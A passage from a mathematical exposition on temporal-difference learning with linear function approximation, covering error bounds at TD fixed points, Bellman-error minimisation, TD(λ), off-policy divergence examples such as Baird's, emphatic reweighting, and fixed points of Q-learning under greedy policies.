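This reproduces the actual ratio. The expression is largest at m = γ², here 0.81, where it equals the general bound. At m = 0 it is 1.35, so the loss of accuracy can vary widely for the same discount factor. Mou and colleagues simulated random walks on two kinds of random graph. Their factor stayed below a small constant on one kind, even with 1 − γ as low as 0.00001, but became large on the other.

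They also prove that the general bound reflects a limit on other methods as well as TD. If a learner sees n independent transitions and the number of states is much larger than n², a sample seldom contains the same state twice, and no method restricted to the function class can guarantee a better factor than 1/√(1 − γ²) across all such problems. A learner can do better with longer stretches of experience instead of independent transitions.

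Since nobody can improve the worst case for single transitions, recent work has gone into other settings:

- *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) treats methods that estimate the whole distribution of future reward instead of its average. Its worst-case bound multiplies the squared error by 1/(1 − γ). It also gives a tighter bound that one can calculate when the transition probabilities are known, and an exact one that involves infinite-dimensional objects and is out of reach in practice.
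- *Continuous-time reinforcement learning* (2026) deals with processes that an agent observes at short intervals. Shorter intervals bring γ per step closer to 1, so the classical factor grows without limit although the underlying task is the same. For a sufficiently high discount rate, the paper bounds the error by the best approximation error, up to a constant, plus a term proportional to the square root of the interval. Its measure of error includes the slope of the value function, which matters for choosing actions.

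None of these results bounds the best approximation error itself. If the features are poor, even the best weight gives bad values, and an error within a modest factor of the best is still large.

### The part of the Bellman error that TD leaves alone

Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point or minimize the Bellman Residual?*, points out a simple relation between Bellman error and the projected equation. For any representable V,

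‖T_πV − V‖_d² = ‖ΠT_πV − V‖_d² + ‖T_πV − ΠT_πV‖_d².

The left side is the mean squared Bellman error. On the right, the projected error measures the gap between the estimate and the best fit to its targets, and the outside error measures the gap between the targets and that best fit, which is the closest function the model can represent. The equation again follows from the Pythagorean theorem, because ΠT_πV − V lies inside the function class and T_πV − ΠT_πV is orthogonal to it.

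TD learning reduces the projected Bellman error to zero, and the part of the Bellman error that the features cannot represent has no effect on where it stops. A method that minimises the full Bellman error has to balance both parts. On the cycle, the Bellman errors are 1 + 0.8w and −1.1w, and their mean square is smallest at w = −0.432.

| | w | Value error | Mean squared Bellman error | Projected error (squared) | Outside error (squared) |
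|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the true values | 2.947 | 1.83 | 10.89 | 0.98 | 9.92 |
| TD fixed point | 0.714 | 3.98 | 1.54 | 0 | 1.54 |
| Bellman-error minimiser | −0.432 | 5.65 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

Value error and mean squared Bellman error rank the weights in opposite orders. The Bellman-error minimiser assigns negative values to both states, although no reward is negative, and its value error is larger than the 5.01 at w = 0. The weight with the lowest value error has more than thirty times the minimiser's mean squared Bellman error.

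This may seem to contradict the guarantee that a small Bellman error brings. On the policy's own data, the contraction argument gives

‖V − v_π‖_d ≤ ‖T_πV − V‖_d / (1 − γ),

and Scherrer gives a version with a further constant for other data. For the Bellman-error minimiser on the cycle, the right side is 5.72, barely above the actual error of 5.65. For the TD weight it is 12.4, while the actual error is 3.98. Minimising the Bellman error gives the best guarantee here and the worst estimate, because a lower ceiling on the error need not mean a lower error.

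This ranking does not always hold. On the chain of the previous section, with features 1 and 2 but data that did not follow the policy, the Bellman-error minimiser had the smaller value error. Scherrer also describes a class of problems that favours TD, in which the features can represent the values of one group of states exactly and the process never leaves that group once it enters. TD then finds the exact values for the group, however inaccurate its values are elsewhere. Minimising the Bellman error generally does not, because reducing the errors at states that lead into the group makes the values within it less accurate.

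Scherrer compared the two solutions on random chains of 2 to 30 states, with random features and rewards and four discount factors between 0.9 and 0.999. TD did better on more than half of the problems of each size, but Bellman-error minimisation did better on average because TD occasionally produced enormous errors. Those errors are not evidence against TD on a policy's own data, because Scherrer drew the sampling weights at random and so the bound of 1/√(1 − γ²) did not apply.

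### Projecting at a slant

Scherrer's main result describes both solutions geometrically. With two states, every value function is a point in a plane whose horizontal axis is the value of state 1 and whose vertical axis is the value of state 2. The functions the model can represent form a line through the origin with slope 2. The true value function is the point (5.26, 4.74), which lies below the line.

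The best approximation is the foot of the perpendicular from the true values to the line of representable functions, at (2.95, 5.89). The TD fixed point and the Bellman-error minimiser are oblique projections, which means they reach the line from the true values at a slant. The TD projection runs down and to the left with slope 0.73 and meets the line at (0.71, 1.43). The Bellman-error projection has slope 0.98, which is closer to parallel with the line, so it runs further before meeting it at (−0.43, −0.86).

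The loss of accuracy depends on the angle at which each method meets the line. TD meets it at about 27 degrees, and dividing the perpendicular distance by the sine of this angle gives an error 2.17 times that distance. For the Bellman-error minimiser, the angle is 19 degrees and the ratio is 3.09. The rewards affect the true values but not these angles, so on this cycle neither ratio changes with the rewards, as long as the model cannot fit the true values exactly.

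In general, the TD solution V satisfies

ΦᵀD(I − γP)(v_π − V) = 0.

This follows from substituting (I − γP)v_π for r in the stopping condition. The perpendicular projection would satisfy ΦᵀD(v_π − V) = 0, without the factor I − γP. Yu, Mahmood and Sutton (2018) use this geometric view in *On Generalized Bellman Equations and Temporal-Difference Learning* to bound the distance between the TD solution and the best fit without assuming any contraction. For given features, dynamics and data, some choice of rewards makes the distance equal to their bound.

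If the true values are already on the line, both methods recover them. For example, rewards of −0.8 and 1.1 on the cycle give true values of 1 and 2. The linear system for TD has A = 0.7 and b = 0.7, so TD finds w = 1. Bellman-error minimisation also finds w = 1.

One could try to correct the slant. In the stopping condition, TD weights the Bellman errors by DΦ. To land on the best fit, one would have to weight them by

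X∗ = (I − γPᵀ)⁻¹DΦ

instead. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *O2TD*, call this matrix intractable to compute, since P is unknown, and propose approximations. Expanding the inverse shows what it contains:

X∗ = DΦ + γPᵀDΦ + γ²(Pᵀ)²DΦ + …

Row s of this sum is d(s) times the average discounted total of the features on the way to s. A learner that follows the policy can keep such a running total by multiplying the old total by γ at each step and adding the features of the new state. The drawback is that the total depends on a long stretch of random experience.

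### Longer returns

TD(λ) uses a running total of this kind, called an eligibility trace, with γλ in place of γ. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. Equivalently, TD(λ) changes the target. An n-step target adds up n observed rewards before it bootstraps:

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ).

TD(λ) averages these targets over all n, with weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹ on the n-step target. Setting λ = 0 leaves only the one-step target, while λ = 1 uses the full discounted sum of rewards, without bootstrapping. According to Schoknecht, TD(0) solves the projected problem exactly, while TD(1) projects the solution of the exact problem.

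Longer targets reduce the bias because an error in V enters the n-step target only after multiplication by γⁿ. Averaging γⁿ with the weights above gives a contraction factor of

κ = γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ).

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* shows that TD(λ) converges on the policy's own data to the unique fixed point of the corresponding projected equation. By the Pythagorean argument, the value error there is at most 1/√(1 − κ²) times the best achievable error. This bound is Papavassiliou's formula in another form. For the cycle, the solution is w = (1 + 1.8λ)/(1.4 − 0.45λ).

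| λ | w | Value error | Ratio to best | Bound on ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.714 | 3.98 | 2.17 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.617 | 2.79 | 1.52 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 2.633 | 1.90 | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 2.947 | 1.83 | 1 | 1 |

With n-step TD, the error changes less regularly as n grows. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) states that the n-step operator contracts by γⁿ on the policy's own data, so the bound on the ratio is 1/√(1 − γ²ⁿ) and falls as n grows. On the cycle, however, two-step TD finds the best weight exactly, because two steps lead back to the starting state and the target no longer uses the other state's value. Moving to three steps reduces the bound from 1.71 to 1.46 but gives a worse solution, w = 1.73, with a value error of 2.65.

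Lim and Lee also bound the largest error at any state, for data from any policy, once n is large enough. Their factor is 1/(1 − γⁿ‖Π‖∞), where ‖Π‖∞ is the largest row sum of absolute values in Π. In the cycle, ‖Π‖∞ = 1.2, so the bound gives no guarantee for one-step TD and a factor of about 36 for two-step TD. The bound is much looser because it covers data from any policy.

Setting λ = 1 gives the least bias, but it relies on a long sum of random rewards, which varies more from one sample to the next. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that many experiments, going back to 1988, found faster learning with λ below 1. The theory of this trade-off is incomplete. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) derives error bounds for finite amounts of data as explicit functions of n and λ, and quotes an earlier description of the efficiency of bootstrapping as "a key open question".

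How large λ has to be depends on the problem. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) studies learning when part of the state is hidden and the value estimate is a quadratic function of what remains visible. In that case, the useful measure is the average time over which the target collects observed costs before it bootstraps. Across the settings tested, the midpoint of the transition from harmful to safe bootstrapping came when this time was 1.9 to 3.4 times the hidden variable's correlation time, which measures how long its fluctuations last. A value of λ that is safe in one environment can therefore be too small in another where those fluctuations last longer.

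These results also assume that λ is the same in every state. Yu and colleagues give a counterexample on a two-state cycle with γ = 0.95, λ = 0 in state 1 and λ = 1 in state 2. Every target then bootstraps only from state 1, although the policy visits both states equally often. The features are (3, 1) for state 1 and (1, 1) for state 2. They can represent any value function, so the true values are still a fixed point. But the counterpart of A is no longer positive definite, and learning can move away from the true values even though the policy itself generates all the data.

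## Data from another distribution: poor fixed points and divergence

Training on off-policy data is the more common way to lose positive definiteness. Suppose the policy stays fixed, so P and r don't change, but the sampling distribution d does. The stopping condition is still Aw = b, and any solution still satisfies the projected Bellman equation. But the proof that a solution exists and is stable no longer works.

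### Where the proof fails

The proof relied on the inequality ‖Pu‖_d ≤ ‖u‖_d, which holds when d is the policy's stationary distribution because one step of the policy leaves that distribution unchanged. Under another d, the policy may lead mostly to states that have little weight under d. A large value at such a state adds little to ‖u‖_d, but P copies it to every state that leads there, so it can add a great deal to ‖Pu‖_d.

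Scherrer describes the problem as an incompatibility of norms. P never increases the largest absolute value of a function, and Π never increases its d-weighted length. TD learning combines the two, but P can increase the d-weighted length and Π can increase the largest absolute value.

The chain from the section on stopping conditions, with features 1 and 2 and equal sampling, shows the effect. Both of its states lead to state 2. The function (1, 2) has a largest entry of 2 and a d-weighted length of 1.58. P turns it into (2, 2), which has the same largest entry but a length of 2. Π turns (2, 2) into (1.2, 2.4), which reduces the length to 1.90 but raises the largest entry to 2.4. Together, P and Π multiply the original function by 1.2, and discounting offsets this only if γ is below 1/1.2, or 5/6.

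According to Scherrer, the factor by which P increases one norm and the factor by which Π increases the other can both be on the order of the square root of the number of states.

### Raising the discount factor on the chain

For this chain, A = ½(5 − 6γ) and b = ½, so the fixed point is

w = 1/(5 − 6γ).

The only reward is 1, for the step from state 1 to state 2, so the true values are 1 and 0 for every γ, and the best weight is always 0.2.

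| γ | A | Fixed point w | Estimates for states 1 and 2 | Value error relative to the best | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 | Returns to w |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 and 10 | 12.0 | Returns to w |
| 5/6 | 0 | None | – | – | Always upward |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | −2.5 | −2.5 and −5 | 6.8 | Moves away from w |

At γ = 0.8, learning converges from any starting point, but it assigns a value of 10 to a state that is never followed by any reward. With data from the policy itself, the value error could be at most 1.67 times the smallest achievable error at this discount factor, but here it is 12 times the smallest achievable error. The weights converge normally, so watching them would not reveal the problem.

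At γ = 5/6 there is no fixed point. Changing w moves the two weighted Bellman errors by equal and opposite amounts, so the expected update is α/2 for every w, and w rises at a constant rate forever.

At γ = 0.9 a fixed point exists again, at w = −2.5, but it is unstable. The expected update is α(0.5 + 0.2w), which multiplies the distance from −2.5 by 1 + 0.2α at every step. The weight therefore goes to plus infinity if it starts at 0 and to minus infinity if it starts below −2.5. A smaller step size only slows the divergence. LSTD would return −2.5 without any sign of instability, though its estimates would still be wrong.

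With several weights, the fixed point is unique if A is invertible. It is stable under small expected updates if every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. Positive definiteness guarantees both but is not necessary for either, so learning can still converge when A is not positive definite. Neither condition limits how far the estimates are from the true values.

### A correct answer that learning moves away from

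One might blame the divergence on the model, which cannot represent the values 1 and 0. The original version of the chain rules this out. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, set both rewards to zero, so that w = 0 gives the exact values. They studied fitted value iteration, which refits the model completely to each new set of targets, and found

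w_{new} = (6/5) γ w_{old}.

At γ = 0.9, each round multiplies the weight by 1.08, so a weight that starts at 1 reaches about 47 after fifty rounds. The semi-gradient update also diverges, since it multiplies w by 1 + 0.2α. The correct weight, zero, is a fixed point of both methods, but any deviation from it grows. At exactly γ = 5/6, every weight is a fixed point of this zero-reward chain. For example, a weight of 100 is a fixed point, even though it gives the two states values of 100 and 200 when their true values are zero.

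Tsitsiklis and Van Roy contrast their example with an earlier one by Dimitri Bertsekas, in which the weights converged, but to a poor approximation, even though the model could have come close to the true values. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example, the model could have matched the true values exactly.

The outcome depends on how often each state appears in the data. If p is the share of state 1, then A is negative when

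p > 4(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ).

At γ = 0.9 the threshold is one third, and at γ = 0.99 it is about 4 per cent. An agent that follows the chain leaves state 1 after one step and then stays in state 2, where every update moves w toward zero. More generally, on the policy's own data, raising a state's estimate because the next state looks valuable does no lasting harm, because the agent then updates the next state too. Off-policy data can repeatedly include the first update without the second.

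In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy thank Richard Sutton for pointing out that their chain would no longer be a counterexample if the states came from the process itself. They also show that, for any sampling distribution over two or more states and a discount factor close enough to 1, one can construct a chain with zero rewards and a single feature on which TD(0) diverges. Sampling all states equally therefore does not guarantee convergence, because the distribution has to suit the transitions.

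### Baird's counterexample

Leemon Baird published a larger example in 1995. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* present a version with seven states and eight weights. The estimated value is 2wᵢ + w₈ for each upper state i, numbered 1 to 6, and w₇ + 2w₈ for state 7. The target policy, whose values the agent is trying to estimate, always takes a "solid" action that leads to state 7. The data come from a behaviour policy that takes the solid action one time in seven and otherwise takes a "dashed" action, which leads to one of the six upper states at random, so all seven states appear equally often. Every reward is zero and γ = 0.99.

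The seven feature vectors are linearly independent, so the model can represent any values, as a table can. Every fixed point has zero Bellman error and gives the correct values. Even so, the weights diverge for any positive step size when w₇ starts at 10 and every other weight starts at 1.

Sampling noise is not the reason, because the expected updates diverge too. From this starting point the six upper states keep a common estimate U. Let L be the estimate for state 7. The Bellman errors are B_U = γL − U and B_L = −(1 − γ)L, and one expected update changes the estimates by

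ΔU = (α/7)(10B_U + 2B_L) and ΔL = (α/7)(12B_U + 5B_L).

The coefficient of 12 arises because updates at all six upper states increase the shared weight w₈, which counts twice in the estimate for state 7. At the start U = 3 and L = 12, so B_U = 8.88 and B_L = −0.12. In units of α/7, U rises by 88.6 and L by 106.0. After discounting, the target for the upper states rises by 104.9, more than their estimate does, so the update increases their Bellman error. Only the updates at state 7 decrease w₈, and the error there is just 1 per cent of L.

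The system of two equations has two growth rates that sum to (α/7)(17γ − 15), so at least one is positive whenever γ exceeds 15/17, or about 0.88.

Shen and colleagues' theorem on unrestricted functions located the stationary points but did not show that learning reaches them. In Baird's example, the model can represent any value function that a table can, but each update changes the values of several states at once, and learning can diverge. Refitting the model completely to each set of targets would converge here, because the fit would be exact and the procedure would be equivalent to tabular value iteration. On Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's chain, even complete refitting diverges.

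### How poor a fixed point can be

An algorithm that always finds the fixed point would remove the divergence but not the poor estimates. *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (Kolter, 2011) shows that their error can be arbitrarily large, even when the model can come very close to the true values.

His example has two states, each equally likely to lead to state 1 or state 2. The discount factor is 0.99 and the true values are 1 and 1.05. The model has one weight, w, with features 1 and 1.05 + ε for a small ε. With ε = 0.001, setting w = 1 gives estimates of 1 and 1.051, so the best approximation is nearly perfect.

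The policy spends half its time in each state, and data in that proportion gives a TD fixed point of w = 0.998. If state 1 instead makes up 0.71 of the data, the fixed point is w = 3.68, and the value estimates are 3.68 and 3.86. At a share of 0.712, the fixed point is w = −5.27 and is unstable. Between these two shares, A passes through zero while b does not, so the error grows without bound as the share approaches the point where A is zero. The same can happen for any positive ε.

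Kolter concludes that convergence is not a sufficient test of an off-policy method. This applies to gradient-TD methods, which can converge on off-policy data, but to the same fixed point as semi-gradient TD.

He also gives a condition on d that restores an error bound:

‖ΠPΦw‖_d ≤ ‖Φw‖_d for every w.

The original proof required P not to lengthen any function at all. Kolter's condition concerns only functions that the model can represent, and it measures their length after projection. Under this condition, the TD solution V satisfies

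‖V − v_π‖_d ≤ [ (1 + γκ)/(1 − γ) ] ‖Πv_π − v_π‖_d.

The number κ measures how far d departs from the policy's stationary distribution μ. It is the largest value of √(μ(s)/d(s)) over all states divided by the smallest. On the policy's own data, κ = 1 and the factor is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which gives a looser bound than those in the previous section.

The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, partly because it does not involve γ. In Kolter's example, it holds only until state 1's share of the data reaches about 0.51, but problems do not begin until near 0.71. The chain with equal sampling violates the condition for every γ, because ΠP multiplies representable functions by 1.2, yet at γ = 0.5 its value error is only 1.25 times the smallest achievable error.

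### The deadly triad

*Off-policy methods with approximation* calls the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad" and gives the rule "Any two are OK, but not all three". On the chain at γ = 0.9, removing any one of them stops the divergence. A table with an entry for each state learns the correct values, 1 and 0. Training on complete returns instead of bootstrapped targets leads to w = 0.2, the best fit. Training on data collected by following the chain leads to w = 0.

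The list omits exploration, the maximum over actions and neural networks because divergence does not require them. Baird's example diverges with a fixed policy, a linear model and, in its expected form, no randomness. Even dynamic programming, which uses the exact transition probabilities, can diverge with function approximation. Updating every state equally often counts as off-policy because the updates do not follow the policy's own distribution of states.

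A method that combines all three ingredients of the triad can diverge, but it doesn't always. The chain has all three at γ = 0.8 and converges, and at γ = 0.9 it converges if state 1 makes up less than a third of the data. Whether the updates converge depends on A, which is determined by the features, the transitions, the discount factor and d together.

"Any two are OK" also needs qualification, because it concerns only divergence, not accuracy, and applies only to the standard linear methods. On-policy TD learning can diverge with a nonlinear model, and Yu and colleagues showed by example that even a linear model can fail on the policy's own data when λ differs between states.

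Some kinds of function approximation are safe with any sampling distribution. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy divide the states into groups and give each group a single value. Fitting then means averaging the targets within each group, which cannot increase the maximum difference between two sets of targets. The Bellman operator shrinks the maximum difference between two value functions by at least a factor of γ, so combining it with averaging gives a contraction in the maximum norm. The error at any state is at most e/(1 − γ), where e is the largest difference between the true values of two states in the same group. The result holds for the optimality equation as well as for the evaluation of a fixed policy.

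The two-state example with a single shared weight is a model of this kind. Other models that only average their targets, known as averagers, have the same protection. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) argues that averagers seem to require storing many of the training examples, which defeats the purpose of limiting the number of weights. The paper also notes that LSTD has been relatively robust to off-policy data, but its computation per step grows with the square of the number of weights, rather than linearly as in TD learning.

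### Changing the weight of each state

Another approach keeps the linear model and the bootstrapped target but changes the weight on each state. Off-policy data need two corrections because the behaviour policy chooses actions with the wrong probabilities, which affects the targets, and visits states with the wrong frequencies, which affects d.

Importance weighting corrects the targets by multiplying each update by

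ρ = π(a|s) / b(a|s),

where b(a|s) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s. In Baird's example, ρ is 7 for the solid action and 0 for the dashed one. The average update at each state is then correct for the target policy. But Baird's example diverges even with this correction, because it leaves d unchanged.

To correct the state frequencies too, one can also multiply each update by the ratios for all earlier actions. In the long run, this gives each state the share it would have under the target policy, so the stability proof applies again. However, it also gives the updates high variance. In Baird's example, the product of ten ratios is 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, if the behaviour policy chose the solid action ten times in a row, and zero otherwise. The average is 1, but a learner would almost never see a nonzero product.

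Emphatic TD changes d in a different way. It doesn't recreate the policy's own distribution but gives each state a weight f(s) that satisfies

f(s) = d(s) + γ Σ_{s′} f(s′) p_π(s|s′).

Each state's weight is thus its own share of the data plus a discounted part of the weight of every state that leads to it. A state that many updates bootstrap from gets a large weight.

This is enough to restore stability. Replace d by f in the definition of A, and write u = Φz as before. The product u(s)(Pu)(s) is at most half the sum of the two squares, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Substituting the definition of f then gives

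zᵀAz ≥ ½ Σ_s [ (1 − γ)f(s) + d(s) ] u(s)²,

which is positive for every nonzero z if the features are linearly independent and every state appears in the data.

On the chain at γ = 0.9, the weights are f(1) = 0.5 and f(2) = 9.5, so state 2 counts nineteen times as much as state 1. This weighting changes A from −0.2 to 3.4 and moves the fixed point from −2.5 to 0.147. The new fixed point is stable, and its value error under the original, equal weighting is within 1 per cent of the best possible.

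In practice the learner has to estimate f from experience. It keeps a running number F, replaces it at each step with 1 + γρF, where ρ is the ratio for the action just taken, and multiplies the next update by the result. This gives the right weights on average, but F can vary enormously. In Baird's example, a dashed action resets F to 1, and five solid actions in a row, which have a 1 in 16,807 chance, then raise it to about 18,700. The average of F² grows by a factor of more than 0.99² × 7, or 6.86, at each step, so the variance of F has no upper limit.

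Eligibility traces have a similar problem, since off-policy TD(λ) multiplies its running total by λγρ at each step. Yu and colleagues note that the variance of these traces can be unbounded. Earlier methods controlled it by keeping λγρ below 1, but this tends to make λ small, which increases the bias of the solution. Yu and colleagues instead choose λ based on the current size of the trace, so λ can stay large until the trace reaches a chosen limit.

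In tests on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, LSTD failed to give sensible results with a constant λ above 0.7. It was much more reliable with bounded traces. Higher limits on the traces made the estimates noisier at first, but after about 50,000 steps these estimates were more accurate than those of Retrace, an earlier method.

Kolter's method reweights the data to satisfy his condition, which does not require matching the policy's own distribution. It estimates the condition from samples and finds the weights closest to those of the data that satisfy it. Repeated samples of the same state must have the same weight, and similar states should have similar weights, because otherwise the reweighting would change the apparent transition probabilities as well as d. In simulations, the method could improve significantly on ordinary off-policy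 TD, but Kolter leaves open how best to choose the permitted weights in practice.

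## Learning to act: how the maximum over actions changes the fixed points

With a fixed policy, a linear model has one system Aw = b to solve. In Q-learning the target takes the maximum over next actions, so the policy behind the values changes whenever a change in w alters which action looks best. Write x(s, a) for the features of a state–action pair. The expected update is then zero when

Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) [ TQ_w(s, a) − Q_w(s, a) ] x(s, a) = 0,

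which is the same as

Q_w = Π TQ_w.

This is the projected Bellman optimality equation. The operator T has exactly one fixed point, Q∗. T combined with a projection may have no fixed point, one or several, and a stable fixed point may correspond to a bad policy.

### One linear system for each greedy policy

The greedy policy for w takes, in each state, the action with the highest Q_w. Multiplying w by a positive number does not change the ranking of the actions, so the weights that share a greedy policy form a cone with its tip at the origin. There are at most as many cones as deterministic policies. Inside the cone of a policy π, the maximum is simply Q_w(s′, π(s′)), which is linear in w, so the expected update is

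α(b_π − A_πw), with A_π = ΦᵀD(I − γP_π)Φ and b_π = ΦᵀDr.

Here P_π holds the probabilities of moving from one state–action pair to another when π chooses the next action.

Each cone therefore has its own candidate solution, A_π⁻¹b_π, which Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) call the landmark of the cone in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*. The landmark solves the projected equation only if it lies inside its own cone. Otherwise, the updates move w towards it until w crosses into another cone, where a different policy is greedy and a different linear system governs the updates.

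Neither of the earlier contraction arguments covers this case. The on-policy proof needs d to be the stationary distribution of the policy in the target, and a single d cannot in general be stationary for every greedy policy. The tabular proof uses the largest error over all entries, which Π can increase. *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (Carvalho, Santos and Melo, 2023) notes that the projected equation has no solution in general, and that Q-learning may fail to reach a solution when one exists.

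### A problem whose only fixed point is the worst policy

A problem with one state and two actions is enough to show the difficulty. Both actions lead back to the same state. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, action 2 gives a reward of 0, and γ = 0.5. Taking action 1 forever is worth 2, and taking action 2 once and then action 1 forever is worth 1, so Q∗ is (2, 1). The model has one weight, w, and the features of the two actions are 1 and 2, so it estimates their values as w and 2w. Both actions appear equally often in the data.

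If w is positive, action 2 looks better and both targets bootstrap from 2w. The Bellman errors are 1 + w − w = 1 for action 1 and w − 2w = −w for action 2, so the expected update is

α · ½ [ 1 · 1 + 2 · (−w) ] = α · ½ (1 − 2w).

If w is negative, action 1 has the higher estimated value, both targets bootstrap from w, and the expected update is α · ½ (1 − 3.5w). This is positive for every negative w. The expression equals zero at w ≈ 0.286, but it applies only when w is negative, so this value is not a fixed point.

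With small steps, Q-learning therefore converges from any start to w = 0.5, its unique, stable fixed point. The estimates there are 0.5 and 1, and the greedy policy always takes the action that gives no reward, which makes it the worst policy available. Any negative w would produce the optimal policy.

For positive w, the update is the same as in the earlier chain with features 1 and 2, where the fixed point gave the worthless state the higher value. In policy evaluation, this only made the value estimates wrong, but here the agent also uses those estimates to choose its actions.

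A more accurate value function would not correct the ranking, because the best fit to Q∗, w = 0.8, gives estimates of 0.8 and 1.6 and also ranks action 2 first. Negative weights fit the values worse but put the actions in the right order.

The number of solutions changes with the rewards and the discount factor:

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | γ | Solutions | Where Q-learning goes | Greedy policy |
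|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | w = 0.5 | To 0.5 from any start | Worst |
| 1 and 0 | 0.9 | None | Upward without limit | Worst |
| −1 and 0 | 0.9 | w = −0.43 and w = 2.5 | To −0.43 from any start below 2.5 | Worst at −0.43, optimal at 2.5 |

In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) analyse the same three cases for one weight, non-negative features and a fixed sampling distribution. The outcome depends on how γ times the average product of a feature and the largest next feature compares with the average squared feature. In this problem the two quantities are 3γ and 2.5, so the outcome changes at γ = 5/6. Above that value, the equation has either no solution or two, depending on the sign of the average reward weighted by the features.

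In the last row of the table, the solution with the optimal policy is unstable. A run that starts above 2.5 diverges, but its greedy policy is optimal throughout. A run that starts at 1 converges to weights whose greedy policy is the worst one. The weights therefore don't need to converge for the policy to be good, and a good policy isn't guaranteed when they do.

### The same failure without bootstrapping

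In the one-state problem, the model cannot represent Q∗. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives three examples in which the model can evaluate each deterministic policy exactly on the states that the policy visits. In each example, the agent starts in state A and makes a single choice, to go left through B and D or right through C and E. The undiscounted rewards total 0 on the left-hand path and 2 on the right-hand path. The model uses one shared value for B and E and another for C and D. The examples differ only in when the rewards arrive along each path.

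The learning method is approximate policy iteration. It fits the values to the complete returns of the current policy on the states that policy visits, switches to the action at A that leads to the state with the higher estimate, and repeats.

| Example | True values of B and D | True values of C and E | Estimates for B and C after going left | Estimates for B and C after going right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
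| Oscillation | 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | Alternates forever |
| Several fixed points | 0 and −1 | 2 and −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | Keeps its first deterministic policy |
| Worst policy | 0 and −1 | 2 and 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | Always ends on the left |

In the worst-policy example, an agent that goes right learns the correct values of 2 for C and 3 for E. But B shares its value with E, so B appears to be worth 3, and the agent switches to the left. There it learns the correct values of 0 for B and −1 for D. C shares its value with D, so the right-hand path appears to be worth −1, and the agent never goes back. Going right is optimal, and the model can evaluate that policy without error, but learning moves away from it.

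Young and Sutton trace all three outcomes to one mismatch. The fit is accurate on states that the current policy visits, but the improvement step relies on the values of states that this policy seldom or never visits. Their argument does not involve bootstrapping, and approximate policy iteration does not bootstrap. They also prove that, for linear models that can exactly evaluate every deterministic policy on the states it visits, fitting to bootstrapped targets with a maximum has the same fixed points as fitting to complete returns.

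Sampling every state equally would remove the dependence on the current policy, but it might not prevent the bad outcome. With bootstrapped targets, the estimates for B and C would then be 1.33 and 0.67 in the first example, 0.67 and 1.33 in the second, and 2 and 0 in the third. Each example has a single solution, and the agent goes left in the first and third.

Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods 30 times on each example. Actor-critic methods train a separate policy using estimated state values. All three methods consistently ended at the inferior policy in the worst-policy example. Q-learning moved towards the better policy at first, then away from it as its evaluation improved. On the oscillating example, Q-learning kept switching, while the actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of the two actions. Young and Sutton then gave a neural network separate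 inputs for each state. A network with four hidden units learned good policies on all three examples. With two hidden units, 23 of 30 runs on the worst-policy example converged to values that favoured the inferior policy, and the other seven oscillated.

By contrast, a policy-gradient method that uses complete returns adjusts the policy in the direction that increases the expected return. It can stop at a local optimum, but the best policy it can represent is always a stationary point. Young and Sutton note that value-based methods remain attractive because they reduce the variance of such updates.

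Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration*, report that learning from complete returns can have stable suboptimal equilibria, even with a table of values, if the greedy actions receive far fewer updates than the others. They prove convergence to the optimal values when each episode updates only its first state–action pair and all actions in a state have the same chance of an update. Tabular Q-learning does not need that condition, so the bootstrapped maximum is the safer choice in this setting.

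In 2018, Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier described a related fault called delusional bias. Suppose the features allow a greedy policy to turn left at the first junction or at the second, but not at both. Updates made at different times can still produce a value that depends on both turns, because each maximum is taken over the actions in a single state. The agent then pursues a return that no policy in its class can achieve. Young and Sutton see this as closely related to their own examples. In those, an update made for one policy also changes the values of actions that policy does not take, and the values then no longer suit the policy that becomes greedy next.

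### When the data follow the policy

A Q-learning agent usually collects its own data with an ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. The sampling distribution therefore changes as soon as the greedy policy does, which makes the expected update discontinuous at the boundary between two cones. With fixed sampling, the expected update is continuous there because the two actions involved have equal estimates.

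The one-state problem shows the effect if the rewards are 1 and −1, with γ = 0.5. Under equal sampling, Q-learning converges to w = −0.286, which gives the optimal policy. Now suppose that the agent samples its own actions and takes the greedy one 95 per cent of the time. Just above w = 0, it mostly takes action 2, and the expected update is α times

0.05 · 1 · 1 + 0.95 · 2 · (−1) = −1.85.

Just below w = 0, it mostly takes action 1, and the expected update is α times

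0.95 · 1 · 1 + 0.05 · 2 · (−1) = 0.85.

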